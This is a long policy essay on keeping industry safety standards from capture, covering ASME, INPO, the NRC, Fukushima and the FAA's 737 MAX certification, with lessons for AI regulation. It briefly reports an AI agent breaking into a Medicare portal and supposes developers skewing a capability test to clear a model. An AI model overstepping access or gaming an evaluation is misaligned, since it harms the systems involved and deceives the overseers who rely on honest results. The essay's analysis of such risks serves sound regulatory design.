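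John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for a boiler insurer. They helped draft a letter in which McDonnell & Miller asked ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as the two had expected. Hardin prepared the reply himself, which the procedure allowed as long as the answer was "unofficial".

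The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, warned that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not comply. No committee had voted, and the text of the code had not changed.

In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that ASME was liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that customers acted on the letter because of ASME's reputation, and that liability would encourage ASME to police the people who used it.

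At least five people at ASME now review an interpretation before it is issued, up from two. ASME publishes its replies, which used to go only to the person who asked, and tells readers they can appeal. Staff and committee members must sign a conflict-of-interest policy. An AI standards body would need the same protections for questions such as whether early access for paying customers counts as a "release". Without them, a chairman employed by a developer could answer that question by letter, and the balance of the full committee would make no difference.

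Antitrust law would help an AI standards body less than these two cases suggest. Both lawsuits came from a competitor that had lost sales and could afford to sue. If every developer on a committee voted to weaken a safety test, they might all gain, and there would be no excluded rival to sue. The weaker test would put the public at risk, but members of the public would have no lost profits to recover. Congress also reduced the legal threat in 2004 by limiting standards bodies' liability to actual rather than triple damages if they notify the antitrust agencies and follow open, balanced procedures. The companies on their committees can still owe triple damages.

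### How a private code gains force

In *Allied Tube* the Supreme Court described how the electrical code controlled the market even though it had no legal force of its own. Many state and local governments adopted the code with little or no change. Testing laboratories usually would not certify a product that did not meet it, many inspectors and contractors would not use such a product, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not comply.

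A government that adopts a code by naming it (incorporation by reference) adopts either a fixed edition or whichever edition is current. Federal rules limit agencies to the edition they name, so later revisions do not apply until the agency acts again. Several state courts have objected to laws that adopt future editions in advance, because such laws give legislative power to a private body, a concern similar to the one about FINRA.

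Under fixed adoption, the old code stays in force until a public authority accepts the new one. This protects the public if a private body weakens its code, but it also delays improvements. In Minnesota, for example, a state committee reviewed the changes in the 2026 electrical code, noted its concerns, considered costs and prepared recommendations for a board meeting the following January (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2025). A delay of some months matters little for wiring that will last fifty years, but an AI test could stop being useful in that time.

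State adoption also gives the losing side another chance. ACCA, a trade association for air-conditioning contractors, failed to win the exemptions it wanted from the 2026 shock-protection rules. It accepted that the Council's decision was final within the NFPA and said it would help contractors seek state and local amendments. A developer that lost a vote in an AI standards body could likewise seek amendments in every state that used the standard. But it would have to win in public each time, and a win in one state would leave the standard intact in the others.

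A legislature could combine the two methods for AI by automatically accepting revisions that tighten a requirement and requiring a new public decision before any revision that loosens one takes effect. Someone would still have to decide which revisions loosen the standard, and a court might object to even this much delegation.

Insurers can be stricter than the code. In the forum thread that brycenesbitt started on copper-clad wire, one contractor describes rewiring a large block of flats with copper because the owners could not get insurance with the old aluminium wiring and electrical panels. An insurer has to pay if the building burns down, so it has its own reason to demand safer wiring. This incentive would be weaker for AI catastrophes, because losses could exceed anything an insurer can pay and insurers have little claims history to base prices on.

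### The owner of a certification mark

Certification lets customers see whether a product meets a standard, usually from a mark on the product, such as the UL mark on electrical goods. Under US trademark law (15 U.S.C. 1064(5)), anyone can petition at any time to cancel a certification mark's registration if its owner produces or markets the goods or services that the mark certifies. The owner must also control how others use the mark, and may not discriminate by refusing to certify a product that meets the standard.

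If an AI developer registered a "safe model" mark and put it on its own models, a rival or a public-interest group affected by the mark could seek to cancel the registration. An independent body could own the mark instead and require any developer using it to accept the body's tests and amendments. A developer that dropped a safeguard on its own would lose the mark, even if no law required the safeguard.

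But the rule applies only to the mark's owner. A trade association can own a certification mark even though its members sell the certified goods, so six developers could set up a non-profit, have it register the mark, and control the standard through its board. Trademark law also sets no minimum for the standard.

### Who attends AI standards committees

ISO, IEC and other bodies already run committees on AI. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about them, using standards for fairness in language models as a case study. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Faster routes exist, such as letting an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval, but they are still slow compared with AI development and involve less scrutiny, which makes corporate capture easier.

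ANSI forbids undue financial barriers to taking part in these committees, but time is the larger barrier. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Few small companies or people from poorer countries take part, and delegates from those countries often abstain.

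Large companies can also get around the rule of one country, one vote. Interviewees described multinationals placing experts on several national committees, each of which helps decide how its country votes. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, but it may represent a narrower range of interests than that number suggests, because a company with staff in twenty of those countries can argue its case in each one. A cap on each interest's share of the final committee would not prevent this, because companies exert their influence earlier, inside the national delegations.

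OpenAI and several other developers of advanced models, by contrast, were largely absent. Interviewees thought these developers had little reason to learn the procedures. Internet companies need common standards for their products to work together, but an AI model works without a shared safety standard. The developers preferred newer industry groups, which write similar documents faster and work more closely with them.

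Wider participation slowed the committees because people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the regulars had almost settled. Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants for academics and participants from poorer countries, which might address both problems by letting the same people keep attending. Their evidence is insiders' accounts, and they caution that one case study does not represent every area of AI. Fairness may also be especially hard to reach consensus on, because countries have different equality laws.

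Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, reaches a similar view of the delays after analysing more than 500 AI standards. He warns that legislators are passing responsibility to relatively opaque and sometimes captured technical bodies, and recommends continually updated standards, with rapid-response groups for urgent changes. The NFPA and ANSI procedures allow some of this, since the NFPA can issue interim amendments between editions and ANSI lets a body keep a standard permanently open to comments. But each substantive change to an American national standard still needs public notice and a chance for objectors to respond, so continual updating would not cut the time for a change to days.

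Roberts and Ziosi would instead divide the work. Traditional bodies would write general procedures for well-understood problems, and faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed tests. In the invented clause, the traditional body would keep the sentence about capability C and safeguard S, and a faster body would choose test T and its pass mark, which would keep T up to date. But if an industry consortium set the pass mark, developers could weaken the standard without a vote by the traditional body, so the balance rule would have to cover the faster body too.

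## Nuclear power: peer review backed by a regulator

American nuclear plants operate under two sets of safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, writes binding rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the utilities set up, fund and govern, writes more demanding standards that are not legally binding. Most of INPO's directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects, and consumers and public-interest groups have no vote. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, nevertheless told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

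### Why the utilities founded INPO

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Founders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to its published transcript, that by April and May many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. The presidential commission on the accident recommended strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities created INPO in December 1979.

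Until then the utilities had mostly worked alone. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, Joseph Rees quotes officials who remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". As his title suggests, they changed because an accident at one utility could turn voters and the government against every reactor in the country, so each company's future depended on the worst operator. The fear was realistic. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies, the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

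The utilities also shared financial liability for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys as much private liability insurance as it can get, and after a major accident all of them owe extra premiums. Reddy, a commentator on AI insurance, argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and treats it as the cause of INPO. But the utilities shared this liability before Three Mile Island without founding anything like INPO, so the fear of losing the whole industry was probably also needed.

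### How an evaluation works

INPO judges plants against performance objectives, which describe good operation but let the plant decide how to achieve it. Austin (1988), the president of Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC papers that show how this worked at the company's Peach Bottom plant. One objective was that managers should monitor the plant's work in order to improve it. Evaluators watched managers, found that they were too little involved in daily activities, and recommended that they observe operations more often. The plant then had to say how it would respond.

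Broad objectives like this go out of date more slowly than a fixed test, which would suit AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that static standards soon become obsolete and that auditors should examine a developer's processes and culture as well as its models. But applying broad objectives depends much more on the inspectors' judgement, because two honest people can disagree about whether a manager is sufficiently involved.

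As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about twenty people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. INPO matched industry salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

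INPO then rated each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every rating. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants rated 1. The oil-spill commission quotes one chief executive as saying that this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

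INPO otherwise shows its assessments only to the chief executives and site managers, and removes a plant's name before sharing lessons from it. It does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the ratings have become more generous. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticized INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and has asked whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

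Insurance makes it hard for a utility to leave INPO. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost power through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which may look at INPO's ratings and charges less for plants with good ones. No utility had tried to resign from INPO by 2010. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably put its cover at risk.

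The utilities jointly control INPO's standards through its board, so they could agree to weaken them. Unlike FINRA, which must file rule changes with the SEC, INPO does not have to file changes with the NRC. But no single utility can weaken the standards on its own. Plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and the oil-spill commission concluded that INPO appears to have helped. Nobody can separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC and the insurers, who were inspecting the same plants.

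### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom shows what this peer pressure could achieve alone. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline at the plant and told the chief executive. A year later they gave it a rating of 5. According to the oil-spill commission, a 5 meant a shutdown by 2010, but Peach Bottom kept running after receiving one. Philadelphia Electric's managers reacted so defensively that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive and then went to see him. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a string of operator errors. INPO improved the rating to 4 that November, after the plant had made some progress.

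In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make its control-room operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' behaviour, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 24 March 1987, according to an NRC notice, the agency received information that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the only reactor still running.

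The company asked INPO to assemble a panel of industry advisers, but kept blaming the operators. In August, Pate warned a committee of the company's board that the company's approach to managing nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed. In December, the company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. INPO's reviewer later read them and found an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at the same time.

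On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board committee again. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January and wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart, after what the company described as radical changes (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

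The NRC's papers and Pate's chronology both attribute the shutdown to the reports of sleeping operators. They are better evidence than the oil-spill commission's account, which credits INPO's concerns, because the people involved wrote them at the time. INPO had made damning findings for more than two years and given its lowest rating, but had not got the management replaced. NEIL's knowledge had not been enough to bring about that change either, although the company had agreed in 1984 to let NEIL have INPO's evaluation reports.

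The NRC's closure of the plant gave the directors a strong reason to listen to INPO, which told them that their own executives were at fault. The NRC later wrote that the company gave a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". The regulator's order probably made the change possible, and INPO's letter helped determine who had to leave.

### The NRC's rules and the backfit test

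The NRC changes its binding rules by notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, takes written comments, and answers them when it issues the final text. Commenters can improve a change, though they cannot block it. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule letting applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. It received nearly 140 comments, some from critics who feared it would lower standards, and added a subsection confirming that the standards stayed the same, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

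*Backfitting*, section 50.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a further test that the NRC must usually pass before it imposes a new requirement on an existing plant. The NRC must show in a documented analysis that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of the public, and that this increase justifies the cost to the plant. Suppose the NRC wants an old plant to install a second backup generator for $40 million. If the generator would make the plant only slightly safer, the proposal would fail even if the price were $4 million.

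The test does not apply if the change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules, or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. In the second case the NRC must order the change whatever it costs. The NRC can also redefine what counts as adequate. Whether a new safeguard has to pass the test therefore depends largely on whether the NRC classes it as necessary for adequate protection or as an improvement on it.

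The backfit rule also applies when NRC staff interpret an existing rule in a new way and a plant has to change something as a result. The change needs the same justification as any other backfit, so the regulator cannot avoid this requirement by reinterpreting a standard instead of amending it.

The rule protects companies that built a plant to an approved design from open-ended costs, and it protects their customers from some of the bill. The NRC says the process ensures discipline and predictability. People who live near an older plant bear the remaining risk when a worthwhile safeguard is not required because it falls short of "substantial". The rule sets no matching test for loosening a requirement. In December 2025 the NRC proposed to let its aircraft-impact assessment rule lapse (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*). In July 2026, following an executive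 order that called for "stringent thresholds", it proposed new limits on the design changes it can demand from plants using certain pre-approved designs (NRC, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*).

An AI developer would have a weaker claim to this protection, because a reactor has to earn back its cost over decades, while a developer may replace a model within a year. An AI standard could reverse the burden of proof by requiring anyone who proposes dropping a safeguard to first document that the public would be no less safe.

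### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulators had legal authority too, but they let the operators shape how they used it. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, TEPCO.

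Its evidence concerned particular requirements. The first was that plants should be able to survive a long loss of all electrical power, like the one at Fukushima. The Nuclear Safety Commission, one of the two regulators, told operators they did not need to consider such a loss, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The parliamentary commission had to use its legal power to obtain proof of this because the other regulator, NISA, had failed to answer several requests.

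NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power. A professional society of civil engineers wrote the method for estimating wave heights, with improper involvement from the power companies, and NISA accepted it without checking it. NISA also kept secret its instructions to reconsider the plant's tsunami defences, so no outsider could ask why nothing had happened.

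Earthquake protection followed a similar course. After Japan revised its guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO's final report was due in June 2009, but the company privately put it off until January 2016. TEPCO had not made the necessary reinforcements to the three reactors that melted down.

According to the parliamentary commission, TEPCO resisted new rules because they could interrupt operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The postponed measures might not all have withstood so large a wave. But an American plant owner who objects to a new requirement can argue from a published test, and the NRC must explain its reasoning in writing. In Japan, operators could delay a requirement in private talks, and a regulator that accepts such delays cannot give a peer-review body the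 support that the NRC gave INPO at Peach Bottom.

### Whether AI developers meet the same conditions

INPO had few member companies, and they shared liability, competed little with one another, and answered to a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers come closest to meeting the first condition, a small membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, fewer than the number making any controlled good used in nuclear technology.

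That can change quickly, as it is starting to in the nuclear industry. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, and several others were undecided. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. A peer body for AI would have the same difficulty getting new developers to join, including foreign ones, and an accident at a company that had never joined could still bring restrictions on all developers.

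AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson premiums, though Reddy uses the nuclear scheme as a model for AI insurance. If six developers each owed up to $1 billion after an accident at any one of them, each would have a strong financial reason to ask how the others test their models. But the developer that had the accident would also pass most of the bill to its rivals, so the scheme would need strict inspections from the start.

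The third condition fails most clearly. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer could help a neighbouring plant without hurting his employer's business. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting inspector from a rival would learn how a model was trained. The oil-spill commission saw a similar obstacle to an INPO for oil, citing a warning from Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore drilling regulator, that companies might be reluctant to share confidential information with one another. It added that oil executives would need assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. A peer body for AI could rely on permanent staff instead of inspectors from rival companies, but it would lose some current expertise. It would also lose much of the peer pressure, unless the chief executives still met to hear the ratings.

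Public authority over AI exists but is erratic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says three states have laws on safety frameworks and the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on "unspecified criteria". The threat of a blocked release may well make developers cooperate. But a peer body that found a dangerous model would have no published federal standard to cite when it asked the government to step in.

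Analysts draw different conclusions from this. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* and think voluntary bodies can play an important part by drawing on developers' expertise. Lawfare ranks competition between laboratories first among the problems any regulator must solve. It argues that the Frontier Model Forum, the main AI industry body, lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight it would need. Devanney would rely on mutual liability and considers INPO's inspectors far better than the NRC's.

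The electric utilities' record with coal ash, the toxic waste from their coal plants, is evidence against relying on voluntary measures. After political opposition blocked regulation, the utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing the ash, and the federal environmental agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The lack of a regulator may not fully explain the failure, because the utilities did not share liability for coal ash as they did for reactors. But the dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants, and its experience with INPO was not enough to make it manage its coal ash safely.

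## Aviation: a state agency holds the rule and delegates the checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for aircraft, interprets them, grants exemptions, approves designs and punishes breaches. Manufacturers have no vote on the standards, but the FAA relies on their employees for much of the checking. That checking failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, while the written standard stayed in force.

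### How the FAA changes a standard

The standards for large passenger aircraft are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. Like the NRC, the FAA changes them by proposing a rule, taking public comment and issuing a final rule. Before proposing a rule, it often asks an advisory committee of manufacturers, airlines, unions and other groups to recommend wording. This lets the industry shape a rule early, as it can at FINRA, but the FAA can reject the advice.

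A manufacturer that cannot meet a requirement can petition the FAA for an exemption. It must explain why the exemption would serve the public interest, and show either that safety would not suffer or that another measure would protect passengers equally well. The FAA generally publishes a summary of the petition and invites comments. In late 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the 737-7, the smallest MAX, because its engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine's housing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another MAX model in flight. Senator Tammy Duckworth urged Boeing to drop the request, and it did that month. She could object because the petition was public, whereas an AI developer can exempt itself from its own framework without telling anyone.

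The FAA can also add requirements for a single design. If an aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules don't cover, the agency writes "special conditions" meant to make it as safe as the rules make other aircraft. It wrote them in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. The holder of an AI standard could likewise add requirements for one model with a dangerous ability that no existing test covers, without reopening the whole standard. But special conditions still depend on good checking. Two 787 batteries failed within ten days in January 2013, one of them catching fire, and the FAA grounded the US fleet of 787s. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery and that the FAA had missed this.

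A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft must usually meet the latest standards for the parts it changes significantly, but the FAA can accept an older standard where the newer one would be impractical. The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967 and later certified the 737 MAX as a modified version of it. An AI standard with a similar rule would give developers a reason to describe a new model as an update of an old one.

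### Checking by the manufacturer's employees

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, someone has to find that its design complies with each applicable clause. Congress lets the FAA delegate these findings to qualified private people. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who worked for the manufacturer but reported to the agency on certification. In 2005 the FAA created a scheme that lets a company run a unit of such people, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. The unit's members acted for the FAA but reported to Boeing managers.

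Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the MAX crashes, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegation let the FAA use engineers who knew the aircraft far better than its own staff did, but Boeing paid and promoted them. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House transportation committee, 39 percent of the unit members who replied said they had experienced potential undue pressure.

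### The 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, which made the controls feel lighter than the standards allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

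FAA rules require more dangerous failures to be less likely. In the classification Boeing used, a "major" failure could occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, those limits allow a hundred major failures a year and one catastrophic failure a century. The rules also say that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so under its assessment MCAS could rely on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. That design could not have passed if Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic.

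The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser's movement alone, without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that four members of Boeing's delegated unit knew about this test and none told the FAA.

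Boeing made MCAS much stronger in 2016. The first version could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees and needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high g-force. The revised version could also act at low speed, needed only the high angle of attack, and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about half its full nose-down travel. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS could activate repeatedly.

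The FAA as an institution did not know what it had approved. The inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers did not and that Boeing sent no certification documents describing it. A review by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its submissions. Boeing's chief technical pilot also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA group that set training requirements agreed without knowing about the low-speed version. Boeing had a commercial reason to limit pilot training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions.

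In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors gave different readings did not work on most of the aircraft. The company planned to fix the warning in 2020 and did not tell the FAA about the problem until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States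 followed on 13 March. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event.

The wrong severity rating kept the rule against single faults causing catastrophes from applying, so Boeing did not need to weaken it. An AI developer's staff could likewise keep the invented clause about test T from applying by assuming that an amateur would give up after one failed attempt. They could then report that the model lacked capability C, and the developer could release it without safeguard S.

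In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. Only about $244 million was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

### The 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's input. The FAA must approve each member of a large manufacturer's unit, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. The FAA must also validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings on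 critical design features, a requirement that addresses the faulty MCAS rating.

An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, reducing opportunities for retaliation, but that the company still influenced unit members' pay and layoff rankings. The panel had few ways to test whether unit members would speak up under pressure, and influence over pay is an obvious way to discourage them. An AI body could avoid much of this problem by employing its own testers, though it would have to compete with developers for staff.

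The FAA can also withdraw delegated work. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing do the final safety sign-off on each new MAX. It let the company resume some of these sign-offs only in September 2025, with FAA inspectors doing the rest. A regulator can take work back only if it has inspectors available to do it.

### Congress relaxes a deadline

The 2020 act also set a deadline for better cockpit warnings. After 27 December 2022 the FAA could not certify a large passenger aircraft unless its alerting system ranked warnings by urgency and helped pilots decide what to do first. The MAX 8 and 9 were already in service without such a system. Boeing expected to have the MAX 7 and 10 certified in time but fell behind. In July 2022 its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not help.

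Boeing and its supporters argued that pilots who move between MAX models would be safer if the cockpits were alike. Relatives of the crash victims and the American Airlines pilots' union opposed extending the deadline. On 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline passed, a new spending law lifted it for aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 act.

Congress attached two conditions. The MAX must get an additional way of checking angle-of-attack data, and pilots must be able to silence false stall and overspeed alarms. The requirements apply to newly built MAX aircraft from one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and to those already flying from three years after certification.

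Congress relaxed the deadline mainly because of commercial pressure, since nobody had discovered that good cockpit alerts mattered less than it had thought in 2020. But the conditions it attached cover the whole MAX fleet, including hundreds of aircraft that the original deadline would never have affected, and they address problems that the crews of both crashed aircraft faced. The final package may have made passengers safer overall. Because the deadline was in a statute, Boeing could not get it lifted by persuading FAA staff in private. It had to ask in public, where opponents could demand something in return.

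### Standards across borders

The FAA's standards must also fit with those of other countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum international standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council of 36 states adopts or amends a standard by a two-thirds vote (24 states). The change then goes to all member states and takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of them, now 97, register disapproval. ICAO says a new standard takes about two years on average from proposal to adoption. Airlines and manufacturers can contribute to the technical work but cannot vote.

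Article 38 of the convention lets a country depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers different rules necessary. The country must notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a country that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells the other members. A country can therefore keep a weaker rule without permission, but keeping it secret would break the convention.

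Disclosure has practical consequences in aviation. Countries must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates unless the standards behind them fall below ICAO's minimum. An aircraft that failed an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must have the failure noted on its certificate, and it needs permission to enter each foreign country. An AI treaty could copy this by letting countries refuse models certified under a weaker standard. A refusal would be harder to enforce for models than for aircraft, which have to land, because people can download a model once its developer has published it.

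### Amodei's proposal for an AI agency

Aviation has become a popular model for AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests no longer went far enough. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests, much as the FAA can with aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which an evaluator could not block a release.

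Anthropic's accompanying Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Each developer would publish and follow a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and hire an independent evaluator to review that report publicly.

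The agency could act if:

1. the developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
2. the evaluator was not independent or competent enough;
3. the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the work properly;
4. the risk assessment or the evaluator found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

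Despite the comparison with the FAA, these provisions do not require a developer to get a certificate before each release. A developer could release a model and face action afterwards, whereas the MAX could not carry passengers until the FAA approved it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's agency as able to block a release "immediately, from Day 1", but Anthropic presents the blocking powers as options and suggests lawmakers could start with something lighter.

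The developer would still write its own safety framework. Anthropic's proposal would require it to describe its process for changing that framework, but not to get anyone's consent. A developer could delete safeguard S from its framework, although the agency could still act if an evaluator then found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's power to act would then depend on what counts as "significant", and the proposal sets no equivalent of the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit. To copy the FAA fully, Congress would have to let the agency write the tests and safeguards itself.

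The proposal handles checking better than the arrangement that failed at Boeing. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted reports and could publish their disagreements. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and a common fund could pay them. But one suggested limit on the agency's power would stop it from acting on its own view of the risk, so it would have no grounds to intervene if a competent evaluator with full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe. The FAA, by contrast, could ground the MAX even though its own process had approved the aircraft.

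### Australia's plan

The New Daily's *PM outlines standards for AI, data centres in major speech* (2026) reports that in July Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legal standards for AI within a year and compared the technology's impact with that of commercial air travel a century ago. His government gave more detail after learning in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI sent its warning to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day.

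On 10 November 2026 the government announced mandatory standards and a new regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies: maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards as technology changes.

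The last duty matters most here, because it would make later amendments binding on companies that had not agreed to them. But the law firm Piper Alderman notes that the government has published no draft bill and has not defined "frontier AI company", "serious risk" or the size of the penalties. In the firm's account, the announcement also leaves open who will update the standards and how. If each company's published framework supplies the detail, the regulator will enforce promises that the company can rewrite.

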